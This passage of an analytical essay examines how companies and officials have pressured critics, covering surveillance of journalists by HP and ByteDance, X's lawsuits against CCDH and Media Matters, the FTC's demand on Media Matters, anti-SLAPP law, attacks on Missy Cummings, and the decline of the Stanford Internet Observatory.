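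Hewlett-Packard's chairwoman, Patricia Dunn, lost her post, though she said she had believed the methods were legal. The company paid $14.5 million to settle a civil case brought by California's attorney general. A judge dismissed the criminal charges against Dunn, but one of the investigators was eventually sentenced to three months in federal prison. Congress made it a federal crime to obtain telephone records under false pretenses.

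At a New York dinner in November 2014, Emil Michael, a senior vice president of the ride-hailing company Uber, suggested spending a million dollars on researchers to look into the private lives of hostile journalists. He singled out Sarah Lacy, an editor who had accused Uber of sexism. Another guest, the editor of BuzzFeed News, published the remarks. Michael apologised and said they did not reflect his views. The chief executive, Travis Kalanick, publicly criticised him but kept him on. No evidence has emerged that Uber carried out the proposal.

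BuzzFeed News also reported that an Uber manager had looked up the trips of one of its reporters without her permission. New York's attorney general investigated, and in 2016 Uber agreed to restrict employees' access to riders' locations. It also paid $20,000 over a separate failure to report a data breach promptly.

In December 2022 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, admitted that employees on an internal audit team had looked up the TikTok accounts of two journalists, one at the *Financial Times* and one who had moved from BuzzFeed News to *Forbes*, and of a few people connected to them. The team was looking for the source of leaks. It compared the journalists' IP addresses, which give a rough location, with those of ByteDance employees to see who might have met a reporter, but did not find the source. Two months before the admission, TikTok had publicly disputed a *Forbes*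 report that a ByteDance team planned to monitor particular Americans' locations. ByteDance fired four employees and called their conduct a misuse of authority.

Hewlett-Packard and ByteDance were trying to catch insiders who talked to the press. A company may legitimately investigate a breach of confidence by its own staff, and neither company needed to frighten a reporter to do so. But employees who learn that their employer can trace a journalist's calls or movements have good reason to stop talking to reporters, even when they want to report a danger to the public. Without these sources, a journalist may keep writing about a company but have much less to reveal.

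### Why Facebook's opposition research differs

In November 2018 the *New York Times* reported that Facebook had hired Definers Public Affairs, a consultancy run by veterans of Republican politics, to work against its critics. Definers encouraged reporters to examine financial links between the billionaire George Soros and groups in Freedom from Facebook, a coalition that wanted the company broken up. Soros's foundation said it had supported two of the groups but had not funded any campaign against Facebook. Facebook ended the contract the day after the report, and its departing head of communications took responsibility for hiring the firm.

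Definers' work for Facebook was lawful opposition research, the practice of collecting and circulating unflattering facts about an opponent. Definers did not threaten anyone or impersonate anyone to obtain private records. It gave its material to journalists, who could check it, ignore it or report on who was circulating it. Asking who pays for a campaign is also fair under Lewandowsky's principle that both sides owe the same openness. The objections to what Facebook did are ethical. Soros was already the subject of antisemitic conspiracy theories, and somebody had left a pipe bomb at his home a few weeks before the story appeared. A company that portrays such a person as secretly behind its critics may put him in danger even if each fact is accurate.

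Michael's idea at Uber was closer to intimidation, because it concerned journalists' families and private lives, which had no bearing on whether their reporting was accurate.

### How much stays hidden

Outsiders learned of these acts because somebody noticed or talked. The Steiners spotted a strange car, a Hewlett-Packard director quit, a dinner guest published what he had heard, and people inside ByteDance spoke to *Forbes*. Baugh's team used prepaid cards, overseas email accounts and false names, and a less observant couple might have blamed angry sellers. These four cases imply four more if half of all such schemes come to light, and nearly two hundred more if only one in fifty does. We cannot determine from criminal cases and admissions which figure is nearer the truth, though they reveal motive and method in more detail than a survey could. Open pressure is easier to count because lawsuits,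 such as those brought by the social network X, leave court files. Even the process servers who visited AI campaigners' homes were delivering documents from a public case.

The same records contain almost nothing about other critics. In May 2019 Wymer wrote of Ina Steiner that sometimes "you just need to make an example out of someone", which presents the effect on others as a deliberate aim. But the security team disguised its messages as the work of eBay sellers, so bystanders were unlikely to see them as a warning from the company. Most people first heard of eBay's part in June 2020, when the authorities announced the arrests. The news may have frightened some writers by showing what a large company's staff had done, and reassured others because the culprits faced prison. David Steiner told the court in 2022 that he feared other companies would treat the campaign as a blueprint.

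## Lawsuits and official demands against critics: the court record

A lawsuit names the person or company behind it, so its target doesn't need the police to trace rental cars, as the Steiners did. Motive is harder to establish, because companies and officials nearly always give a lawful reason for a suit or a demand for documents, and a judge has to decide whether that is the real reason. Since 2023, American judges have repeatedly faced this question in cases that began with criticism of X, the social network Elon Musk bought in 2022, when it was called Twitter.

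### How a SLAPP works, and how a court can end one

In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. A company can therefore burden a critic with a claim it expects to lose. At the outset it only has to allege facts that would amount to a legal wrong if true. If the judge lets the claim proceed, the two sides enter discovery, in which they demand documents and question each other's witnesses under oath. Discovery can last years, often costs more than everything before it, and can expose the critic's sources and colleagues.

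The company also chooses its legal claim. It has to prove that the critic published something false to win a defamation suit, but not to win a suit over a breach of its website's terms of use.

California's anti-SLAPP law lets a critic who is sued file a special motion asking the judge to strike the claim before discovery. Turner, Laidman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal From Denials of California Anti-SLAPP Motions* that the motion is much weaker in federal court than in state court. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

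| Step | California state court | Federal court in the Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The critic files the motion | Discovery stops | Discovery can continue |
| The critic shows that the claim arises from speech on a public issue | Required | Required |
| The company defends its claim | It must produce evidence that it will probably win | It faces the ordinary tests for ending a case early, and may rewrite its complaint |
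| The critic wins the motion | The company pays the critic's legal fees | The company pays the critic's legal fees |
| The critic loses the motion | The critic can appeal at once | Since October 2025 the critic usually has to wait until the case ends |

In *Gopher Media v. Melone*, a dispute over a company's Instagram and Yelp posts about a restaurant owner, an enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit ended the right to appeal immediately when a judge denies an anti-SLAPP motion. The court raised the issue itself. It held unanimously that such a denial is too closely tied to the merits of the case to justify a separate appeal, and that a higher court can correct any mistake after the final judgment. A critic can still ask the trial judge to certify an important legal question for early appeal, or ask the appeals court for a special order, but either can refuse.

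Four of the judges wanted to stop applying the law in federal court altogether. Five other federal appeals courts have largely stopped applying such laws. Two judges defended the rule on legal fees, which remains in force for now. Turner and colleagues had filed a brief in favour of immediate appeals, but their account of the ruling is careful.

Losing the right to an immediate appeal matters because defence costs deter bystanders. In the earlier example, an anti-SLAPP law cut a nonprofit's cost of defence from $500,000 to $50,000. If judges wrongly refuse one motion in five, and an immediate appeal costing a further $100,000 always corrects the mistake, the average cost of defence is $70,000. Without the appeal, the nonprofit must pay for the whole case whenever a judge gets it wrong, and the average rises to $140,000. A group that gains $5,000 by publishing would then decide not to publish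 if it put the chance of a suit above 3.6 percent, instead of 7.1 percent.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ended immediate appeals for online services, as it had for critics. The ruling applies when a judge denies a service immunity under Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for what users post. The ruling went against Meta, and Cope (2026) criticises it in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms … to Fight Lengthy and Costly Lawsuits*.

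### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a nonprofit that studies hate speech and misinformation online. Its head, Imran Ahmed, was one of the five people the State Department acted against in December 2025. In February 2023, CCDH estimated that ten accounts Musk had reinstated could bring Twitter up to $19 million a year in advertising. X, formerly Twitter, sued CCDH that July.

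X said CCDH had broken the site's terms of use by scraping (automatically collecting) posts, and had used another organisation's login to a commercial database of posts. It also relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. According to X, CCDH used the material for a "scare campaign" that drove advertisers away, and X sought compensation from CCDH for the lost revenue.

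Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's case against CCDH on 25 March 2024, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's copy of the order. X had not alleged that the reports were false. Breyer held that it could not use a contract term against scraping to seek damages for harm to its reputation without proving defamation. The anti-hacking claim failed because X had not shown the kind of loss the law covers, such as damage to computers or data, as Gurakar explains for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Breyer wrote that the case "is about punishing the Defendants for their speech", as Kolodny reports in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. He thought X might also have wanted to deter other critics.

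Judges rarely make such a plain finding about a company's purpose, and Breyer could base his on X's own complaint. But the ruling protects researchers less than CCDH's supporters suggest. Gurakar calls it a precedent, and the Knight First Amendment Institute says it reaffirms protection for researchers who scrape. Gurakar's organisation and the Institute had filed a joint brief supporting CCDH. A trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, and Breyer did not recognise a general right to scrape. Platforms have sound reasons to limit scraping, including their users' privacy.

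X has since rewritten its terms. Under the version that took effect in November 2024, anyone who breaks the terms and views more than a million posts in a day owes X $15,000 for each million. This means X doesn't have to prove its losses, which it had just failed to do. The new terms also send disputes to courts in Texas, where federal judges do not apply the state's anti-SLAPP law. The timing doesn't prove that the CCDH ruling prompted the changes, and the charge affects only large-scale collection. But a researcher who relied on CCDH's victory could now face a different claim in a less favourable court.

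X also appealed. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 30 September 2026, and the judges seemed unconvinced by X. One questioned its claim for contract damages and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. CCDH had won in eight months, and by the hearing it had spent another thirty defending that win. It kept publishing reports about X throughout. The court record doesn't show whether other groups dropped similar work, though researchers have said in surveys that they fear a suit from X.

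### Media Matters: one article and five legal fronts

Media Matters for America, a liberal nonprofit that monitors conservative media, reported on 16 November 2023 that X had shown major companies' advertisements beside antisemitic posts and that Musk had endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Several companies paused their advertising, and Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit".

X sued Media Matters and the article's author, Eric Hananoki, in Texas on 20 November. It accused them of manufacturing the pairings by using an account that followed only extremists and big brands and refreshing the page until the advertisements appeared. X said that, for some of the companies, nobody else had seen such a pairing. This complaint about method is reasonable, since readers could have taken a rare event for a common one, but X could have made it by publishing its own figures instead of suing.

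Politicians joined in within days. In reply to a post about the article, Stephen Miller, then a private citizen and now the White House deputy chief of staff, wrote that fraud was illegal and that there were more than two dozen conservative state attorneys general. Missouri's attorney general answered within hours that his team was looking into it, according to the D.C. Circuit's order of October 2025.

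| Action against Media Matters | Began | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| X's lawsuit in Texas | November 2023 | Media Matters was still fighting it in October 2025 |
| Texas attorney general's demand for documents | November 2023 | A federal judge blocked it in 2024 as probable retaliation, and an appeals court agreed |
| Suits abroad by X's subsidiaries | After November 2023 | A California judge halted them in April 2025, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the order that December |
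| Missouri attorney general's demand | Early 2024 | The same federal judge blocked it, and Missouri gave up in February 2025 |
| Federal Trade Commission's demand | May 2025 | A judge blocked it in August 2025, and the agency withdrew it in April 2026 |

The California judge thought X had almost certainly sued in several countries "more to bully Media Matters and inflict financial hardship upon it" than to defend its rights. Varona (2025), in *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*, reports that the Ninth Circuit let the Irish case continue because Media Matters had waited too long before trying to move it to California. X's motive did not decide that ruling.

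### What the FTC said it was investigating

On 20 May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, sent Media Matters a sixteen-page demand for twenty categories of material. These included documents about thirteen other organisations, Media Matters' method for evaluating news sources, its budgets, and its studies of online advertising with the underlying data and code. The FTC also demanded everything that X and Media Matters had given each other in their lawsuits about advertising boycotts.

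FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson set out the agency's case that July in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. Any advertiser is free to leave a website it dislikes, but competitors who agree to leave together may break antitrust law. The FTC suspected that advertisers and their agencies had made such an agreement by using shared lists of publishers that were supposedly unsafe for brands. It had seventeen outstanding demands to advertising agencies, trade associations, rating companies and advocacy groups. Ferguson compared the FTC's powers to those of a grand jury. He argued that the public interest in law enforcement outweighed any journalist's privilege, and that Media Matters had not shown that it had gathered the material for publication.

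Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand on 15 August 2025, after finding that the FTC had probably sent it in retaliation for the article. In October the D.C. Circuit voted two to one against suspending her order while the FTC appealed. The majority pointed out that Media Matters had faced lawsuits and official demands almost without a break for two years, and that the FTC did not explain its demand until seven weeks after sending it, once Media Matters had sued. Ferguson had also hired staff who had publicly attacked the group, including one who had called it "scum of the earth". An outside adviser who allegedly met him the month before the demand had asked for money to build a list of "leftists to throw in the DC gulag", which included Hananoki.

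In dissent, Judge Justin Walker read the same facts as ordinary law enforcement. Ferguson had proposed to prosecute collusion, had not named Media Matters when he sought the chairmanship, and had sent sixteen other demands. The article was eighteen months old and did not mention the FTC. In Walker's view, an official who promises to investigate something and then does so is keeping a promise. He quoted at length from Ferguson's predecessor, Lina Khan, who had criticised Facebook by name before she took office and then pursued it.

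The sixteen other demands are the best evidence for Walker's reading, since an agency that only wanted to punish one watchdog had no need to write to advertising firms. But an agency can also use a genuine investigation to retaliate, and the majority, whose ruling did not finally resolve the dispute, noted that the FTC had not shown that its other demands were as broad as the one it sent the watchdog.

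The D.C. Circuit heard the FTC's appeal on 13 April 2026, and its judges were sceptical of the FTC's arguments. Within days the FTC withdrew its demands to Media Matters and to two organisations that rate news sites, NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index. It told the courts that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports that the settlement stops those agencies from steering clients' money according to views about a news outlet's accuracy or ethics, unless the client asks. These restrictions partly support the FTC's account, but they don't explain why it needed information about a nonprofit's editorial methods.

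Media Matters at first opposed the FTC's attempt to drop its appeal, saying that the agency wanted to avoid a damaging precedent. The two sides settled on 4 May. According to Media Matters (2026), the FTC confirmed that the group was not the target of any investigation and promised never to send it a substantially similar demand. Media Matters called the outcome a "complete and total victory". The settlement protects only Media Matters. Other groups can cite the reasoning of two preliminary rulings, but the D.C. Circuit had stressed how unusual the facts were.

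### What Media Matters stopped doing, and what it cost

Three Media Matters staff members described the effects of the FTC's demand in sworn statements to the court. They said the group had chosen not to report on the FTC's conditions on the merger of the advertising companies Omnicom and IPG, although it considered them an unprecedented limit on the companies' speech. They also said that editors took extra care over any article that mentioned the FTC, and that the organisation was struggling to keep staff and was doing less research. Sooknanan concluded that the demand "has had its intended effect", according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana.

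According to the statements, some organisations that used to work with Media Matters contacted it less or stopped altogether, and fewer groups invited it to join campaigns. They had reason to be cautious, because the FTC had asked for all of Media Matters' communications with anyone connected to the thirteen named organisations, and an ally's email could end up in a government file.

This is better evidence than most accounts of intimidation. The witnesses swore to their accounts and named a particular story that the group had dropped. The FTC did not deny that the harms had occurred, but argued that Media Matters had inflicted them on itself. The D.C. Circuit had already rejected that argument in the Texas case, reasoning that the group had sensibly avoided creating documents it might have to surrender. All three judges agreed that the loss of allies was not self-inflicted.

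The evidence still has gaps. The judge heard legal argument but no live testimony, so nobody cross-examined the witnesses. Media Matters' staff were describing other people's motives, and some allies may have stayed away because of X's lawsuits, their own budgets or the change of government. Media Matters also had to show harm to win. The dropped story about the merger is hard to explain any other way, but the earlier lawsuits could have caused the staffing problems.

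Media Matters laid off staff and scaled back its work in 2024, a year before the FTC's demand. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker cites a report that Musk's actions had contributed to the strain on the group's budget. In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Media Matters had run up about $15 million in legal fees in twenty months, thirty times the cost of defence in the worked example. By then judges had blocked both states' demands, but the judge in X's Texas lawsuit had refused to dismiss the case.

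The pressure also brought Media Matters unexpected support from libertarian and conservative organisations, which backed it in court or applauded its victory. Berry, Greenberg and Coleman (2026) defended it in *FTC's Retaliatory Campaign Against Media Matters Is Unconstitutional*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The pressure backfired in a sense, but it strengthened Media Matters and the legal rules more than it encouraged other watchdogs to investigate X.

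### What courts accept as proof of a chilling effect

In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, the case of the New Jersey pregnancy centres, the Supreme Court had to decide how much evidence a group needs before it can challenge an official demand. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed 28 categories of documents from First Choice, including the names, addresses, telephone numbers and employers of most donors. His office had received no complaints about the organisation, but he said he wanted to ask donors whether its fundraising had misled them.

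First Choice offered two sworn statements. In one, anonymous donors said they would have been less likely to give if they had known a hostile official might see their details. In the other, the director predicted that recruiting donors would become harder. Neither statement identified a donor who had left. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for a unanimous Court in *First Choice*, still called the evidence and the Court's precedents "more than enough". Judges may draw "commonsense inferences" about how other people will behave, he wrote, and the harm lasts as long as the demand is outstanding. A promise to keep the names confidential does not remove it.

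Gorsuch distinguished the case from *Laird v. Tatum*, the army surveillance case. The plaintiffs there had complained only that the programme existed, while New Jersey had singled out First Choice and threatened it with penalties. A critic who receives a demand can therefore bring a case fairly easily, but a researcher who merely reads about it and changes topic is close to the position of the *Laird* plaintiffs. American courts are least receptive to people affected indirectly in this way, unless the target can speak for them.

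The decision settled only whether First Choice could sue. To prove retaliation, a group must also show that its speech caused the official's action, and Media Matters had shown only that this was likely. The ruling still helped Media Matters right away. Its lawyers pointed the D.C. Circuit to *First Choice*, and the next day both sides agreed to end the FTC's appeal, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Federal Trade Commission Agrees To Permanently End Administrative Investigation of Nonprofit* (2026). The foundation, a conservative group, had won the 2021 case about California's donor rule.

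The Steiners could not name a lost source and dropped their claims for economic loss, since someone seeking damages has to prove a particular loss. First Choice could not name a lost donor but still won nine votes to none, because it was seeking permission to challenge a government demand, which requires showing that the demand would deter reasonable people. A court's acceptance of a chilling effect is thus good evidence that the fear was reasonable, but much weaker evidence of how many people acted on it. The First Choice decision also concerns officials, so it does not settle what a company must show to obtain a critic's records in a private lawsuit, as OpenAI has tried to do with subpoenas to nonprofits.

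### Pressure that never reached a judge

Facebook stopped a research project at New York University without filing a lawsuit. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy had asked volunteers to install Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they saw each one. The researchers used the copies to study targeting and to find political advertisements that Facebook had failed to label. In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook told them to stop. On 3 August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its advertising archive.

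Facebook said it was protecting privacy, and that the extension collected information, including names and profile links, about people who had never installed it or agreed to take part. The company cited the privacy programme required by its 2019 settlement with the FTC, which had fined it $5 billion after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In that scandal, an academic's app had harvested data on millions of users' friends, so Facebook had good reason to be wary of researchers' data-collection tools.

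The explanation does not fit this project well. The researchers said they collected no names of people outside the study except those of advertisers, who had paid to appear in public. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect users' private posts or information about their friends. Two days after the suspension, an FTC official wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research. A Facebook spokesman conceded that the settlement had not required the suspension.

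Facebook's motive is harder to establish. Edelson told Congress that Facebook had acted hours after McCoy informed it that they were studying misinformation about the attack on the US Capitol. But the dispute was already ten months old, which suggests that Facebook was carrying out an earlier threat. No judge saw its internal messages, so the record is much thinner than the one on eBay. Facebook made the research impossible instead of frightening the researchers out of it, so the loss is not a chilling effect in the strict sense. Any chilling effect would have been on other academics who needed Facebook's data and could see how easily the company could withdraw it.

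Other targets gave way before a court could rule on the case. In August 2024 X sued the World Federation of Advertisers, accusing it of organising a boycott through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, a small initiative that set standards for where advertisements should appear. Two days later the federation closed the alliance, saying that the allegations had drained its resources. The alliance was more an industry body than a critic, but its closure shows how quickly a lawsuit can end an organisation's work. The closure doesn't show whether the allegations had merit.

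Groups that fought the FTC had often complied first. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, handed over more than 41,000 pages and held at least ten working sessions with the agency's staff before it went to court. Media Matters had two large law firms when it sued. Nearly all the public evidence about the effects of the FTC's demands comes from three organisations known to have challenged them, although seventeen demands were outstanding in July 2025. The other recipients may have complied without much trouble, or they may have changed what they published and told nobody.

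## Public attacks on officials and research groups

An accusation made to a large audience can harm a critic as much as a lawsuit, but the accuser seldom has to defend it in court. The accuser can also disclaim responsibility for threats sent by strangers and for a job loss decided by an employer or donor. The engineer Missy Cummings, the Stanford Internet Observatory and a group of Europeans who work on online speech all suffered losses after a prominent person or a government publicly accused them. The losses are well documented, but how far the accusations caused them is harder to establish and varies from case to case.

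### Missy Cummings and Tesla's supporters

In October 2021, news outlets reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car-safety regulator, had picked Mary "Missy" Cummings as a senior adviser. Cummings was an engineering professor at Duke University and had been one of the US Navy's first female fighter pilots. She studied how people use automated systems, including Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. In a 2019 tweet quoted by The Drive, a car news site, she called Autopilot "unreliable and unsafe" and said the regulator should make Tesla turn it off.

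Tesla's supporters reacted within hours. Omar Qazi, who had a large online following, tweeted that if officials took Autopilot away, his side would start a riot that would dwarf the attack on the US Capitol. He later deleted the tweet, apologised and said it was a joke. The blog Observational Epidemiology (2021) reproduces this account from an article in *Slate*, which also described misogynistic abuse. Fortune (2021) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had publicly backed the outrage. On 19 October he wrote, "Objectively, her track record is extremely biased against Tesla" (TTNews, 2021).

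A petition asking the government to review the appointment had almost 10,000 signatures by the next afternoon and more than 28,000 a week later. Cummings offered to meet Musk, who did not reply to her but did reply to an account impersonating her, which drew the attention of some of his 61 million followers to the fake post. She received many attacks, including death threats. *Tesla fan attacks on government's new safety advisor are 'calculated'* (McFarland, 2021) reported that Twitter, which Musk did not yet own, declined to remove the impersonator, and that Cummings deleted her own account.

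Some of the petitioners' objections had substance. Cummings sat on the board of Veoneer, a Swedish company that promoted lidar. Musk scorned this laser-based sensor, but rival carmakers had adopted it. Drive Tesla Canada's *NHTSA Safety Advisor Dr. Mary "Missy" Cummings ordered to recuse herself* put her pay from Veoneer at $400,000. The petition also quoted a joking exchange about a fight between her and Musk, during which she posted an animation of a woman punching a man. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, conceded that some of her tweets were questionable but argued that the public should want critics of a technology to regulate it.

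In 2022 Cummings was ordered to step aside from all matters relating to Tesla, according to Drive Tesla Canada, a site devoted to the company. The petition had asked for a review of her conflicts of interest and may have led to the order, but her recent ties to a supplier of rival technology might well have required her to step aside anyway. After the order, the regulator no longer had her advice on a company it was investigating over at least eleven crashes into stopped emergency vehicles.

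Cummings kept criticising the technology. In February 2023 she warned that people trust self-driving systems so much that it is "injuring them or killing them" (Bove, 2023, *An engineering professor warned that people trust self-driving technology so much*). That July, after leaving the agency, she published an essay in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* on what self-driving cars can teach people about the risks of AI. She argued that automation replaces drivers' mistakes with programmers' mistakes. The attacks may still have harmed her, as she had lost her Twitter account and for a time had no say over Tesla inside the government.

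### How a post can produce threats that nobody ordered

Musk's post about Cummings contained no threat and asked nobody to do anything, and an executive is entitled to call an official biased. But when enough people read a post, it can lead to threats even if nearly all of them behave well.

Suppose a tenth of 61 million followers see a post that attacks a critic. If one viewer in 10,000 writes the critic an angry message, and one in twenty of those messages is a threat, the critic receives 610 hostile messages, about 30 of them threats. These proportions are invented, but they show that a post can lead to many threats even if very few viewers respond. Each sender may think one message is minor, but the critic has to read them all and guess whether any sender is dangerous.

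An accuser can make followers more likely to send abuse by naming a person whom anyone can contact and supplying a grievance that makes hostility feel like self-defence. Followers who see others send abuse may take it for normal behaviour, which fits Penney's account of conformity. Some may also have money at stake. Fortune described the angry fans as "Tesla bulls" who hoped the company's quarterly results would push its shares to a record, and a hostile regulator could threaten the value of those shares.

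Public attacks may also begin before a powerful person joins them. Qazi was threatening riots within a couple of hours of the news, and Musk endorsed existing anger. Iyer reported that attacks on Kate Starbird in partisan media also came before the congressional investigation of her work. A powerful person who joins late can still make the attacks worse by spreading the accusation to more people and making it respectable.

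This makes cause difficult to prove. In another invented example, a critic is receiving four abusive messages an hour, and the rate is doubling every hour as news of her appointment spreads. A celebrity then attacks her in a post, and three hours later she is receiving 40 an hour. The rate would have reached 32 without the post, so the post accounts for only about eight of the 40, rather than the 36 suggested by a simple comparison of before and after.

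A convincing study would need hourly counts from before and after the post, and a comparison with people whom the accuser left alone. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency that investigates crashes, offered a rough comparison. Her agency had sent recommendations on driver assistance to five other carmakers, and she said it never met such a response from outside the Tesla community. That suggests Tesla's following was unusual, but it does not show how much of the response came from Musk's posts and how much from existing devotion. A better test would compare Tesla critics whom Musk had named with similar critics he had not, or compare the abuse one critic received in weeks when he posted about her with the abuse in weeks when he did not. It would also help to know whether the people who sent threats followed him, repeated his wording, or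 told the police what had provoked them.

Homendy also called the attacks a "calculated attempt to distract" from safety problems. She had reason to suspect this, having written to Tesla the day before to complain that it had not acted on her agency's recommendations. But a one-line post and a petition don't establish that the attacks were planned. The evidence supports only the conclusion that Musk publicly endorsed a campaign against an official and drew attention to a forged version of her, when she was already a target of abuse or soon would be.

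Legal or moral blame does not depend entirely on such measurements. A person whose posts have repeatedly preceded threats can expect more after the next post, and can ask followers not to make them. Continuing to post without asking would be reckless, but it would not prove an intention to frighten anyone.

### The Stanford Internet Observatory

The harder question about a research group is often who or what ended its work. The Stanford Internet Observatory, founded in 2019, studied the abuse of social networks, including false rumours about elections and the spread of child sexual abuse material. During the 2020 US election it worked with the University of Washington and others to track false claims about voting, and the partners reported some posts to the platforms.

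Republicans in Congress argued that this was indirect censorship. The First Amendment forbids the government from suppressing lawful speech, and they contended that officials had avoided this limit by working with universities, which then pressed private companies to take posts down. The argument has a factual basis. State and local election officials could send posts to the partnership, and by its own account platforms labelled, removed or restricted about 35 percent of the links it reported. Much of what it reported was lawful speech by Americans. Congress has good reason to ask whether federal officials used academics in this way.

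The researchers replied that telling a company about a post is itself free speech, and that the company decides what to do. The 35 percent figure also means that platforms left about two thirds of the reported links alone. Brandi Geurkink, director of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Hendrix (2024) in the interview *How to Defend Independent Technology Research from Corporate and Political Opposition* that companies largely ignore such recommendations. Her coalition agreed with the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about officials' contacts with platforms, that the government must not coerce companies into suppressing speech. Hendrix is a member of the coalition and disclosed this to his listeners.

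The Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs in *Murthy* in June 2024 without deciding whether officials had broken the law. The plaintiffs had not shown that pressure from particular officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had led to the removal of their posts. People who complain of intimidation have the same difficulty proving that pressure caused a particular outcome.

A House subcommittee under Jim Jordan, a Republican from Ohio, subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory on the theory that its research amounted to "the censorship of disfavored speech". Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reports that conservative groups sued the Observatory and its researchers three times, and that Stanford spent millions of dollars on their defence. It also reports that the committee included undergraduates and graduate students in its demands and published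 their names. An inquiry into contacts between officials and a university needs the correspondence, but it is hard to see why the public needed the students' names.

Michigan Public (2024) reported online harassment and attacks on researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and other institutions. Hendrix said some researchers in the field had received death threats and tried to hide where they lived. Neither account shows who sent the threats or whether the senders had followed the hearings. They plausibly had, since few people would otherwise have heard of these academics.

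By June 2024 the Observatory had shrunk sharply. Its founding director, Alex Stamos, had left that post in November 2023, and its research director, Renée DiResta, left after Stanford did not renew her contract. According to Platformer's sources, another staff member's contract expired, others on the eight-person team were told to look for jobs elsewhere, and the group would do no more research on elections. Jordan responded on X with "Free speech wins again!"

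Stanford disputed the account. In a statement on the Stanford Internet Observatory's website, it said it had not "shut down or dismantled" the group "as a result of outside pressure". It said Stamos had stepped back earlier for personal reasons and the founding grants were about to run out. Under a new faculty director, Jeff Hancock, the group would continue its work on child safety, its journal and its annual conference, and staff would keep studying psychological questions about misinformation in the 2024 election. Stanford also condemned lawsuits and congressional investigations that "chill freedom of inquiry".

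These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The tracking of election rumours as they spread, which had drawn the subpoenas, may have ended while academic research on misinformation continued. Stanford's denial also does not rule out an indirect effect. Michigan Public cited a *Washington Post* report that the Observatory had struggled to raise money in an increasingly hostile climate. If donors stayed away because they feared subpoenas and lawsuits, the pressure ended much of the work even though the university never gave in to it. But foundations also change their priorities, and a group whose first five years of grants are running out may fail to replace them even in a friendly climate.

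Jordan's celebration is weak evidence of why the Observatory wound down, because politicians readily take credit for outcomes they like. The judge's later summary in the visa case is also weak evidence. It said the Observatory "lost its funding and leadership and ultimately wound down" under the weight of the inquiry and lawsuits, but the passage is background that cites the *Post*, and the court did not hear evidence on the point.

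Letters from donors explaining why they declined to give would be much stronger evidence, as would records of Stanford's internal budget discussions. A comparison with similar centres would also help. Starbird's centre at the University of Washington faced many of the same attacks and went on studying rumours during the 2024 election. It had its own funders and a tenured leader, which may be why it survived. The pressure probably did the most damage to groups that were already short of money and relied on staff with temporary contracts.

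The group continued its research on child safety, a subject few politicians attack. This also fits the prediction that researchers under pressure change their topic more often than they stop. Tech Policy Press noted that the Observatory had recently published groundbreaking research on abuse images in AI training data. But Stanford said the new programme followed Hancock's research interests, and a laboratory's agenda often changes with its director.

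### Visa bans for work on online speech

In May 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced visa restrictions on foreigners "responsible for, or complicit in" censoring Americans. An internal memorandum extended the restrictions to their close relatives. Most of the memorandum's examples involved governments using coercive powers, such as threatening arrests over posts on American platforms, fining the platforms or detaining their employees. The State Department first used the policy that July, against a Brazilian Supreme Court justice, several of his colleagues and members of their families.

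The department went much further in December, when a cable told consular officers to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fact-checking, content moderation or similar jobs, and to look for grounds to refuse those who had. On 5 December the European Commission fined X about $140 million for breaking the transparency rules of the EU's Digital Services Act. Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people, and on 23 December he announced measures against five Europeans.

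| Person | Position | What the department objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Thierry Breton | Former European commissioner | A 2024 letter warning Musk that X could face penalties under EU law |
| Imran Ahmed | Head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate | Reports on hate and disinformation, and campaigns aimed at advertisers and platforms |
| Clare Melford | Head of the Global Disinformation Index | Ratings of news sites for their risk of disinformation |
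| Josephine Ballon | HateAid, a German nonprofit | Work for a group that helps victims of online abuse get posts removed and seek legal redress |
| Anna-Lena von Hodenberg | HateAid | The same |

Rubio barred all five from the country and said the department was ready to extend the list unless others reversed course. Ahmed, whose organisation had won its first round in court against X, was living in the United States as a permanent resident. Two days later, he obtained a court order that temporarily prevented his detention.

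The department's justification is strongest for officials who use state power against American platforms. A European regulator can fine a company for carrying speech that the US Constitution protects, and Americans may lose access to that speech if the company removes it. Breton's letter is the closest example, although he had left office by the time the department acted. The justification is much weaker for the other four, who could publish, petition and persuade but could not fine anyone. The department reportedly looked for evidence that EU member states were using the Digital Services Act to censor online content and found none.

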